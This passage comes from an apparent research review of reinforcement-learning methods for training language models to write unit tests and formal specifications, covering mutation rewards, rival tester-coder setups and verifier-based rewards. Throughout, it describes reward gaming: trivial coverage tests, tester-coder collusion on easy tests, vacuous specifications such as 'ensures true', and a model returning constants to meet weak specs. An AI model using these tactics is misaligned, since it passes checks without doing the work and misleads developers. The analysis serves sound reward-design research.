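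After 50 steps, the extra terms had kept the inputs more revealing, but only 40.66% of the tests were correct, compared with 47.04% without the terms. The correct tests caught 13.67% of the wrong programs, slightly fewer than the 14.36% caught without the terms. This model was evidently limited mainly by its ability to predict outputs.

The model rewarded for revealing tests made more mistakes on its own tests because it chose harder inputs, not because it had become worse at predicting outputs. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped inputs between a model rewarded mainly for correctness and one that also had the first extra term. On identical inputs, the second model predicted outputs better. A stronger model would probably benefit more from such a reward, since it could correctly predict the outputs for more of the hard inputs it chose.

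### Mutants as a reward

Programs with small planted faults, called mutants, can replace the sampled wrong programs. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each new test only for catching mutants that the earlier tests in its suite missed. A test that passes on the correct program but catches no new mutant receives a penalty, which grows as the suite gets longer. A test that fails on the correct program also receives a penalty.

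On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter model killed 74.03% of mutants with an average of 6.14 tests. CodeRM-8B, the test-writing model it was trained from, killed 45.53% with 7.61 tests. Without the rule that only new kills count, the share of mutants killed fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the share stayed high, but the average suite grew to 14.20 tests. Using the trained model's tests to choose among ten candidate programs gave a correct program for 48.78% of problems, compared with 45.73% for CodeRM-8B's tests, a much smaller gap than the one in mutants killed.

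One example shows what the reward encourages. A function checks whether rotating a list can put it in order, and a mutant of it omits the check for rotations by one place. The older model tested [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], which needs a larger rotation, so the mutant passed. The new model caught the mutant by testing [2, 1], which needs a rotation by one place.

In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) give each test's share of the credit to the part of the answer that contains it. In ordinary GRPO, nine useless tests each gain as much as the one good test beside them. They also give a bonus to a suite unless another in the group is at least as good with fewer tests, or better with no more tests. The table compares their method with others on the same 4-billion-parameter model, counting at most five tests per suite.

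| Measure | Untrained | Plain GRPO with a mutation reward | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants killed, Python library functions | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| Correct tests, same functions | 27.6% | 42.0% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| Real wrong submissions caught, CodeContests | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the model trained on artificial mutants but also caught more mistakes that people had made. However, a mutation reward is not enough by itself, because the model trained with plain GRPO caught slightly fewer of these mistakes than the untrained model.

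Incorrect tests are a concern if the tests will be used to reward code. Ockhamareto's larger versions killed more mutants, but their tests were correct less often, falling from 68.8% at 4 billion parameters to 64.2% at 9 billion and 60.1% at 27 billion. A correct program would fail about two in five of the largest model's tests. The reward's weighting may be partly responsible, because its main score gives mutants killed a weight of 0.8 and correctness 0.2. A 20-point fall in correctness therefore lowers the score only as much as a 5-point fall in mutants killed.

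A model can also game mutation rewards. Zhu and colleagues include a small reward for specific and varied assertions, and cap it so that the model cannot keep earning more by adding assertions. A harder problem is that a test may check details that the request leaves open. Some of their mutants replace a piece of text with an empty string or the word "MUTATED". A test that demands the exact wording of an error message would kill such a mutant, but would also reject a correct program that words the message differently. Running the test on the reference solution would not reveal this fault, because the reference solution passes. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes more generally that checking tests against a reference assumes that the tests ignore the reference's incidental behaviour.

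Both methods show the model a correct program while it writes the tests. That makes the outputs easier to predict than in the two-stage task, where the agent has only the request, so the results may not carry over.

### Coverage as a reward

Coverage takes less compute to measure than the number of mutants killed, but it is easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues give it no weight because a test can run a function and assert only that its result "is not None", meaning it returned something. Such a test can run every line of a sorting function, yet all four wrong programs in the earlier sorting example would pass it.

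A coverage reward can also miss good tests. Bruches and colleagues describe a system at Meta that used mutants to guide test writing. Many of the tests that engineers accepted improved the mutation score considerably without increasing line coverage.

Coverage is more common as a reward in hardware design, where much of the work is finding inputs that exercise a circuit. *CovR* (2026) gives coverage the largest weight in its reward, above successful compilation and correct format, and *CHORUS* (2026) notes that such rewards have a long history in directed test generation. For software tests, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends using execution results as the main reward and adding coverage when exploration matters. This seems safer, because a test must reach a line of code to expose a fault there, but reaching the line does not show that the test would detect the fault.

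### Using these scores in the two-stage task

Any of these scores could replace the language model's grade for the tests, but if the code is rewarded for passing the agent's own tests, that reward could still outweigh the test score. In the sorting example, ten copies of the easiest test caught one of the four wrong programs, while a demanding suite caught all four. Suppose the test score is the share of wrong programs caught, and the agent's code passes 60% of the demanding suite and 100% of the easy one. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the demanding suite earns a higher total reward only if the test score's weight exceeds $0.4/0.75$, or about 0.53. With MONA, any positive weight is enough. CURE avoids the conflict by scoring the code on trusted tests.

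## One model for tests and code, or two rivals

A developer without the trusted tests that CURE relies on has to score programs on tests that a model wrote. This makes *collusion* possible, meaning that the test writer and the coder both gain from weak tests, as when one model does both jobs. Collusion requires no plan, as the DeepMind experiment showed. One proposed remedy is to train two models and reward each for defeating the other.

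### The case for two models

A *white-box* test writer sees both the request and the program, while a *black-box* test writer sees only the request. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it whenever a larger number appears. A black-box test writer might try [3, 1, 2], which the program handles correctly. A white-box test writer can notice the starting value and try [−5, −2], for which the program wrongly returns 0.

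Code-A1 argues that a single model that writes both code and tests faces a dilemma. If it doesn't see the code when writing tests, the tests are generic and miss bugs specific to that program. If it does see the code, it can write trivial tests that suit the code and earn reward by passing them. The paper concludes that white-box testing, in which the test writer sees the code, is safe only with two models.

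### How Code-A1 works

Code-A1 trains two copies of one language model separately, one as the coder and one as the tester. Each training problem comes with a reference solution.

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester reads the problem and the program, then writes eight suites of exactly five tests.
3. A computer runs every test input on the reference solution. It discards inputs that cause an error and repeated tests, and corrects wrong expected outputs.
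4. Each program runs on the new tests written for it and on tests that earlier programs failed.
5. The coder earns more for passing tests, and the tester earns more for correct tests that the program fails. GRPO updates each model on its own rewards.

The fixed number of tests stops the tester from writing only one safe test, or from writing hundreds so that a few might expose a bug.

The Mistake Book, the paper's store of past failures, keeps a count for each test. The count rises when a program fails the test and falls when a program passes it. A test is removed when its count reaches zero. If the store has tests for a problem, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones, so an old bug that returns can still lower the reward when the new tests are easy.

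The tester's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)A ,$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that run on the reference solution, do not repeat another test and predict the right output. The paper calls these tests valid. $A$ measures how hard the tests are for the program. If $p$ is the program's pass rate on the new tests and $h$ its pass rate on stored ones, then

$$A = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the store has no tests for the problem,}\\ \tfrac12\,(h-p+1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

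The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives the tester's reward when the store is empty, assuming that every test runs and none repeats.

| Suite | $V$ | $p$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All valid, program always passes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All valid, program passes half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All valid, program always fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
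| Every predicted output wrong, program fails the corrected tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, replacing tests that the program always passes with tests the program passes half the time raises the tester's reward by 0.25 and lowers the coder's by 0.5. If one agent received both rewards for its tests, its total would be $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ with the easy suite and $0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$ with the harder one, so training would favor easy tests. This is the collusion that Wang and colleagues warn about. It disappears when the tester's update uses only the tester's reward.

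### Wrong and impossible tests

A tester that is rewarded more when programs fail could cheat by predicting absurd outputs, but the reference solution corrects them. The reference solution does not prevent tests that are correct but far too hard. If every program fails every test, the coder learns nothing from GRPO. The validity term discourages such tests because the tester has to predict each output itself, and an input whose answer it cannot work out usually lowers $V$.

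The strength of this pressure depends on the store. Suppose the tester replaces one easy test, which it always predicts correctly and the program always passes, with a harder one. It predicts the harder test's output correctly with probability $q$, and the program fails that test with probability $f$. With an empty store, the replacement raises the tester's reward if $q + f > 1$. Once there are stored tests, difficulty counts for half as much and the condition becomes $q + f/2 > 1$. For a test that the program fails half the time, the tester must therefore predict the output correctly more than 50% of the time with an empty store and more than 75% of the time with stored tests.

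Wang and colleagues tested what the predictions contribute by training a 1.5-billion-parameter tester that wrote only inputs and took all its expected outputs from the reference solution. This tester moved towards difficult tests faster. When it later had to predict the outputs too, only 11.18% of its tests were correct, compared with 16.29% for the untrained model. But the coder trained against it scored almost as well as the one in the full method, 56.59% against 56.95%. Impossible tests therefore did little visible harm to the coder here, and the greater harm was that the tester became worse at predicting outputs.

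Removing the validity term ($\alpha = 0$) made training erratic. With $\alpha = 1$, the tester converged on trivial tests and the coder's rewards became inflated. The paper's Mul score measures a tester's ability by multiplying the share of its tests that are correct by its mutation score. At 1.5 billion parameters, Mul was 7.14 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3.94 with $\alpha = 0$.

### What Code-A1 achieved

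The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult Python problems. They compared Code-A1 with ordinary training on the dataset's trusted tests and with self-play, in which a single model wrote both programs and black-box tests. The code scores below are the share of problems solved with one program per problem, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Size | Measure | Untrained | Trusted tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
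|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Code | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 1.5B | Mul | 3.63 | – | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| 3B | Code | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 3B | Mul | 8.91 | – | 15.09 | 15.29 |
| 7B | Code | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |
| 7B | Mul | 14.72 | – | 19.52 | 19.74 |

Code-A1 did at least as well as training on trusted tests at every model size, a good result given that it uses none. Its lead over self-play is much less impressive. The paper highlights that Code-A1's 3-billion-parameter tester, with a Mul of 15.29, beat the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's 14.72, but so did self-play, with 15.09. Self-play also had the higher mutation score at all three sizes, even though Code-A1 is mainly meant to produce tests that find more bugs. Code-A1 came out ahead on Mul only because more of its tests were correct.

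Competition between the models during training may matter less than the quality of the tests it produces. When the researchers trained a new coder on a fixed set of tests from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter tester, the coder scored 56.75%, only 0.2 points below the full method. A coder trained on the untrained tester's tests scored 55.40%.

The trained tester's tests were also slightly better than the untrained tester's for choosing among 16 finished programs. With programs from the trained 3-billion-parameter coder, the score was 67.81% using the trained tester's tests and 67.45% using the untrained tester's. The tester was given only the problem for this task, so it could not use what it had learned about reading programs.

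### Separate models or separate rewards?

Code-A1 changes several things at once. It gives the two roles separate parameters, opposes their rewards, lets the tester see the code and checks every test against a reference solution. The experiments do not support the claim that separate parameters are what prevents collusion.

The paper does not report the crucial comparison, a single white-box model trained with the same rewards. It cites earlier work on reward tampering to support the claim that such a model would collude. The closest evidence is an ablation at 1.5 billion parameters that kept the two models separate but hid the program from the tester. The coder's score fell to 55.00%, slightly below the 55.88% of single-model self-play, which was also black-box. Separation alone therefore brought no benefit, and letting the tester see the code raised the coder's score by about two points.

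Two models that share no parameters can also settle on easy tests together. With $\alpha = 1$, the tester earned full reward for trivial valid tests, and the coder earned full reward for passing them. This was effectively collusion, and it disappeared when the tester's reward also depended on making programs fail.

A single model can write both programs and white-box tests without colluding with itself. The method of Xu and colleagues shows a model one of its own recent programs and asks for a test. At first, the test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution passes it and it doesn't copy an example from the problem. Once about 75% of the tests meet this standard, the model sees only programs that failed a trusted test. Its test then gets a reward of 1 only if the reference solution passes it and the faulty program fails it, so a test too easy to expose the fault gets nothing. Easy tests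 don't raise the programs' reward either, because only the dataset's tests score the programs. The researchers added the first phase because, with the later reward alone, their smaller model had almost nothing to learn from for long periods.

MONA also gave one model separate credit for its tests, and the tests did not collapse. The protection against collapse seems to come mostly from keeping the coder's reward out of the tester's update. Training two models is a simple way to guarantee this, but it costs more, and a developer can get the same effect in one model by assigning credit carefully.

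Every way of assigning credit still needs the reference solution. Without it, the tester in Code-A1 could win every time by predicting wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues list this need as a limitation and suggest that agreement among several sampled programs might replace the reference. But programs can agree because they share a misunderstanding, as *LLM-Based Test Generation* warns, and the risk seems real for Code-A1, whose coder and tester start as the same model.

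A reference solution can also make a rival tester too strict. One of the paper's examples asks for all unique triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target. An early program reported some triples twice, and the trained tester caught this with inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. This is a good test, but a black-box tester might also have thought of it, because the request rules out duplicates. Another of the trained tester's tests expects [−2, 0, 2] to come before [−2, 1, 1], an order the request never specifies, so a correct program that listed them the other way round would fail. Since the tester gets a higher reward whenever a program disagrees with the reference solution, training could encourage it to look for such accidental differences.

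### UTRL: rivals that do not see the code

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) also trains two rival models, but its tester is given only the request, as in the two-stage task. The method, UTRL, alternates between training the tester and training the coder, starting with the tester.

UTRL removes every test that the reference solution fails. The tester's main reward, $R_{\text{disc}}$, is the share of eight sampled programs that fail at least one remaining test. The coder's reward is its pass rate on the same filtered tests. A wrong test therefore neither helps the tester catch programs nor hurts the coder. To discourage wrong tests anyway, the full reward is

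$$R_T = 0.85\,R_{\text{disc}} + 0.15\,\frac{\text{tests the reference solution passes}}{\max(n,\,12)},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests in the suite.

Because the denominator is at least 12, three correct tests earn only a quarter of the marks for validity, whereas dividing by $n$ would give them full marks. When Lee and colleagues removed this minimum, the tester fell back to writing only two or three basic tests copied from the problem statement. In the first round of training, $R_{\text{disc}}$ rose by only about 0.02, which added 0.017 to the reward after weighting, while going from half the tests correct to all of them adds 0.075. Copying the examples is an easy way to get that larger gain, which may explain the tester's behavior. When the researchers instead removed the validity term, more than half the tests were wrong because wrong guesses carried no penalty.

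UTRL trained 4-billion-parameter models on 15,249 competition problems, and its coder solved 15.3% of new problems with one attempt at each. The same model solved 15.9% when trained with trusted tests and less than 12% when trained with tests written by GPT-4o. The results suggest that a rival tester can nearly replace trusted tests if reference solutions are available.

Lee and colleagues also compared UTRL with CURE, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same number of training problems. When they used UTRL's tests to choose among 32 programs, they got a correct program for 14.1% of problems, compared with 9.7% when they used CURE's tests. Part of the difference may be because UTRL rewards a whole test suite, while CURE rewards each test separately.

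The rivalry made the task harder for the tester. After the coder's training, the share of programs the tester caught fell from 0.626 to 0.375, and further training raised it to 0.447. A third round brought no notable improvement. *ATGen* takes a more aggressive approach, with a code generator that writes increasingly hard bugs to escape the tester.

### ReVeal: one model over several turns

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that revises its own work. In each round, the model writes a program and then tests for it, a computer runs both, and the model reads the results before trying again. Training allows up to three rounds.

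During training, a test runs on the model's program only if the reference solution passes it, and trusted tests score the program. Every step in a run receives a reward for the final program, mostly five times its pass rate. A revised program also earns its improvement in pass rate since the previous round. A set of tests earns the fraction of its tests that the reference solution passes, plus the next program's improvement in pass rate.

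Suppose a program passes 40% of the trusted tests. If the model writes only easy, correct tests, they expose no bugs and the next program still passes 40%. The reward for those tests is 1 for correctness plus 0 for improvement. If the model instead writes a harder suite in which 80% of the tests are correct, and the suite exposes a bug, the next program might pass 90%. The reward for the tests is then 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The reward for the final program is also higher with the harder suite, at 4.5 compared with 2, if there are no further revisions.

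ReVeal thus gives tests the credit that MONA withholds. It can do this because the agent's tests cannot make the trusted tests easier, so they can raise the later score only by helping the model write a better program. The final suite of a run is an exception because no revision follows it. Its reward depends only on correctness, which again favours easy tests.

In the other direction, Jin and colleagues keep the reward for tests out of the update for the program that came before them. They warn that a model rewarded for judging its programs correctly could collude in a different way, by writing obviously wrong programs and then correctly rejecting them. They did not observe this, but their argument suggests that passing credit in either direction can cause problems.

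The model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 11,151 problems. During training, the share of its tests that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, the trained model solved 34.8% of problems with its first program and 38.7% after 25 rounds of revision, without a reference solution to filter its tests. A model trained in the ordinary way, on single programs, reached 32.8%. None of the initially correct programs became wrong during revision, even though about one test in eight was still incorrect.

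The separate reward for correct tests had a mixed effect. After eight rounds, the full method solved 37.7% of LiveCodeBench problems, while a version without that reward solved 38.0%. On CodeContests, the full method solved 30.4% and the other version 28.2%. Much of the useful training signal for the tests may therefore come from how much they improve the next program.

### What the methods still need

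The table compares the methods by their safeguards.

| Method | Models | Test writer sees the program | Check on generated tests | Tests that score the code in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | Reference solution | Generated tests and past failures |
| UTRL | Two | No | Reference solution | Generated tests |
| ReVeal | One | Yes | Reference solution | Trusted tests |
| Xu and colleagues | One | Yes | Reference solution | Trusted tests |

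The two-model methods don't need trusted tests, which is a practical advantage because problems with solutions are easier to collect than problems with thorough test suites. But all four methods need a reference solution during training.

The trained tester doesn't have that filter when it handles a new request. In UTRL, up to about a third of the trained tester's tests were still wrong. At that rate, a correct program would fail about four tests in a suite of twelve, and a coder trained on the suite would get more reward by reproducing the tester's mistakes.

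## Formal specifications in place of tests

A finite test suite leaves some inputs untested, even when a reference solution has confirmed every expected output. A formal specification states what a program must guarantee for every input, and a verifier can prove that a program meets it. An agent could write a specification in the test-writing stage, then earn its code reward by writing a program that the verifier proves correct against it. A wrong program could then no longer pass because the tests missed the inputs it fails on, but the agent could still write a specification that is too weak.

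### What a verifier proves

A specification has a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines what must be true of the output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it. Programmers write preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures` in both Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust code.

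If $P(x)$ is the program's output for input $x$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, P(x)).$$

A verifier translates the program and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver usually can't handle loops on its own, so the programmer adds loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, one invariant is that the current result is at least as large as every number examined so far.

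*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prime-number check that returns "true" only for 3. The check passes a test that uses 3 as input, but it cannot satisfy a specification that requires "true" for every prime, because the verifier would have to prove that it returns "true" for 5, which it doesn't.

Verifiers can fail to prove that a correct program is correct. Wilf and colleagues note that no general tool for a full programming language can accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. An agent can therefore write a correct program and receive no reward because it left out a loop invariant.

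### A specification that any program satisfies

Verification checks that the program meets the specification, not that the specification matches the request. Any program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`. The precondition `requires false` has the same effect, because it leaves no input that the program must handle. Each is a *vacuous specification*, one that rules out little or nothing.

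The incentive to write an easy specification may be even stronger than the incentive to write easy tests, because verification gives no partial credit. Suppose an agent produces a verified program for a demanding specification on a quarter of its attempts, which is about the rate that a model trained by Wilf and colleagues reached on one set of short exercises. It succeeds every time with a vacuous specification. With a grader's score at a weight of 0.1 and full marks for both specifications, the average returns under ordinary reinforcement learning are

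$$\text{demanding: } 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, \qquad \text{vacuous: } 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 .$$

If the grader gave the vacuous specification zero, the demanding one would still need a weight above 0.75 to win. In the earlier example with tests, a weight above 0.4 was enough.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned the full verifier reward by returning constants that satisfied weak specifications it had been given.

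### Soundness and completeness

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines two properties of a specification by comparing sets of input-output pairs. Let $[\![P]\!]$ be the pairs a program $P$ can produce, and $[\![S]\!]$ the pairs a specification $S$ admits. A specification admits $(x, y)$ if $\text{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Post}(x, y)$ is true, so it admits every output for an input that the precondition excludes.

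- The specification is *sound* if $[\![P]\!] \subseteq [\![S]\!]$, meaning that it admits everything the program does.
- It is *complete* if $[\![S]\!] \subseteq [\![P]\!]$, meaning that it admits nothing the program cannot do.

A verifier proves only soundness. The specification `ensures true` is sound for every program and almost never complete.

Other papers reverse the meanings of the two words. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification sound if it admits only what the request allows, and complete if it admits everything the request allows. They also compare the specification with the request, whereas SpecRL compares it with a program. This matters when a request allows several answers. In the earlier example of triples that add up to a target, a specification that is complete in SpecRL's sense would admit only the order that one program happens to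 use. Below, "too weak" means that a specification admits wrong outputs, and "too strict" means that it rejects right ones.

Specifications that pass verification are often too weak, even when they are not vacuous. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted together with their programs. Only 104 were provably vacuous, but 23.6% failed at least one concrete case, for example by accepting a wrong output. One specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

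Only 42.3% of the accepted specifications passed all the study's checks for vacuity, behaviour on concrete cases and agreement with a reference specification. This figure is probably too low, because many of the others failed only because Verus could not prove that they matched the reference, and a failed proof does not establish a real difference. Still, a reward that penalised only `ensures true` would miss most of the weak specifications.

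### Rewarding a specification for rejecting impossible outputs

SpecRL gives a model an existing Dafny program without its specification and asks the model to write one, along with any loop invariants the verifier needs. To measure how much the specification rules out, Huang and colleagues prepare a set of impossible input-output pairs before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the program, five by default.
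2. A computer runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. A language model proposes wrong outputs for each input, three by default, choosing mistakes that a weak specification might admit.

SpecRL alters a program's outputs, whereas mutation testing introduces faults into the program itself. The program always gives the same output for the same input, so it can never produce the altered input-output pairs. SpecRL scores a specification by the share of these altered pairs it rejects.

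The paper's main example is a function that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Suppose the model writes two specifications, both of which verify:

- The weak one requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is at least as large as every element.
- The stronger one has no precondition. It gives the same guarantee and adds that the result is an element of the array if the array is not empty.

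| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | admits | admits |
| **Score** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

The weak specification admits 14 and 100 because both are larger than every element. It admits 99 for the empty array because its precondition excludes that input. The stronger specification covers the empty array but does not usefully constrain the result. Guaranteeing a result of −1 for an empty array would raise the score to 4/4.

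The full reward has four stages, and a specification must pass each stage to reach the next. It earns 0.05 if the output contains Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, another 0.30 if it verifies, and up to another 0.50 in proportion to the share of altered pairs it rejects. The weak specification in the example earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

Without a further rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero for vacuous specifications, and also when the model changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof. This penalty does not entirely remove the incentive to write weak specifications. For the largest-number function, the guarantee that the result is at least −1 is not vacuous, but it rejects none of the four altered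 pairs and would still earn 0.50. A model that rarely gets a strong specification to verify may earn more with one like this, at least early in training.

The verification stage prevents the opposite problem, a specification that gets a perfect score on altered pairs by rejecting everything. A test with an absurd expected output likewise catches every wrong program. When the researchers removed the stage for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average share of altered pairs rejected on a single attempt rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began.

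The researchers trained models on 4,389 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones. With eight attempts per program, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of programs with a verified specification rose from 11.21% to 16.81%, and its share of altered pairs rejected rose from 21.35% to 27.00%. The reported gains of about 50% in verification and 26% in completeness are relative, and each is about 5.6 percentage points. The share of altered pairs rejected must include specifications that failed to verify, since it is larger than the share of programs with any verified specification. GPT-5.1, a much larger model, reached 22.84% and 26.33%. SpecRL clearly improved the small model, but most of the programs still had no verified specification.

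### Comparing with a trusted specification

An earlier method, *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, July 2025), also trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, and compares each specification with one that already exists. The first reward was for code that compiled and verified. The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove, so more specifications verified while their quality fell.

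The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a trusted one. The verifier has to prove two statements:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{trusted}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{model}}, \qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{trusted}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{model}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{trusted}}).$$

The first test requires the model's specification to cover every input the trusted one covers. The second requires it to guarantee at least as much on those inputs. `ensures true` fails the second test unless the trusted specification is vacuous too. On 300 programs assembled from several functions each, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's single attempts that verified rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 14.0% after it. The share with specifications at least as strong as the trusted ones rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

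This reward is all or nothing, so it stops encouraging improvement once the model matches the trusted specification. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. They compared three specifications on eight altered pairs. The last column adds a wrong program that each specification would accept.

| Specification | Altered pairs rejected | Wrong program that satisfies it |
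|---|---|---|
| Trusted: if the answer is "found", some item matches | 2 of 8 | Always answers "not found" |
| Trained with a Re:Form-style reward: also, if the first item matches, the answer is "found" | 5 of 8 | Looks only at the first item |
| Trained with SpecRL: the answer is "found" exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 | None |

The second specification receives the maximum Re:Form-style reward because it implies the trusted specification. SpecRL's reward keeps rising until the specification rejects all eight pairs.

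In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, SpecRL also did slightly better on Re:Form's own measure. With eight attempts, SpecRL produced a specification at least as strong as the trusted one for 9.05% of programs, compared with 7.76% for the Re:Form-style reward. This is better evidence for SpecRL than its lead on altered pairs, because it was trained to reject such pairs.

Trusted specifications may also be unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the ones in Re:Form, and the verifier confirmed only that the programs satisfied them. In the VerusEval study, Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference specifications, reviewed the 61 that were flagged, and found probable defects in 36. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a reference is a limitation, but argue that the model could replace it with a stronger specification as training proceeds. That would help if the reference is too weak, but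 not if it misstates what the program should do.

### Writing the specification first

SpecRL's reward needs a working program to run, and Re:Form's needs a program and a trusted specification. An agent that starts from a plain-language request has neither a program nor a trusted specification at the test-writing stage.

Running the agent's own program later would not solve the problem. Suppose the agent writes a sorting program that always returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and a specification that says the output is always [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The program would pass verification and the specification would reject every altered output, so SpecRL's reward would be 1, even though the specification describes only the program's behavior and has almost nothing to do with sorting. SpecRL avoids this in its own task because the program is fixed in advance and the only aim is to describe it.

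Agarwal and colleagues check specifications against the request using material from the contest site Codeforces. Their benchmark has 581 problems. For each one, an agent reads the plain-language problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. The agent can run the verifier and see how its draft handles three sample cases, all of which a correct specification should accept. It has 75 minutes and a budget of \$2.50.

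On average, the hidden cases for each problem are about 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, about 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. Many of these cases come from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to break other people's programs after those programs have passed the official tests. A hack that Codeforces rejects as illegal becomes an invalid input, which the precondition should reject. If a legal hack makes a program fail, the program's answer becomes a wrong output, which the postcondition should reject.

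Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer can't normally run. The evaluator first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a case. If it can't prove either, it translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. A specification passes only if the result is correct for every case.

| Model | Right on every case | Accepts everything it should |
|---|---|---|
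| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The gap between the columns is the share of specifications whose only fault is being too weak. For GPT-5.3-Codex it is almost 19 percentage points, even though nothing in the task rewarded weak specifications. The last three models scored low because many of their specifications did not compile. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

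### Which mistakes help the agent

The Verus-SpecGym paper explains the possible mistakes with a simple search problem. A program receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent. The table shows four faulty specifications and how each would affect an agent whose code reward depended on it.

| Mistake | Case that exposes it | Effect on the code reward |
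|---|---|---|
| The precondition rules out repeated numbers | The valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Easier to earn, because the program need not handle repeats |
| The precondition does not require a sorted list | The invalid list [3, 2, 3] | Harder to earn, because a correct binary search fails on unsorted lists |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Searching the first list for 24 | Impossible to earn with a correct program |
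| The postcondition allows any position that holds the number | Position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | Easier to earn, because the program need not find the first position |

The agents' real mistakes were similar. Their specifications left out input constraints given in the problem, rejected correct answers, and accepted wrong ones, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem required coprime pairs. For one problem about intervals, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a condition so complicated that it rejected valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

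These errors arose without a reward that favoured one kind over another. Rewarding an agent for code that satisfies its own specification would discourage the mistakes that make correct programs fail, and encourage preconditions that exclude difficult inputs and postconditions that accept poor answers.

A stronger coding model does not necessarily write correct specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. Each problem had only one correct output for each input. The same model solved 153 of them in Python. Some of this difference may come from the language, since models have seen far more Python than Verus. But the result also means that an agent may be able to write the program a user wants and still fail to state what the program should do.

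A language model grader would catch many, but not all, of these errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. A developer who used MONA with such a grader would sometimes approve specifications that were too weak.

### Training models to formalise requests

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) turned a similar check into a training reward. Its models write specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, from a problem's description, its input limits and some test cases, without seeing a program. Evaluating a Lean postcondition on a single case may require a proof, so *AuXSpec* also requires a second version of the postcondition that a computer can run, and separately checks that the two versions agree.

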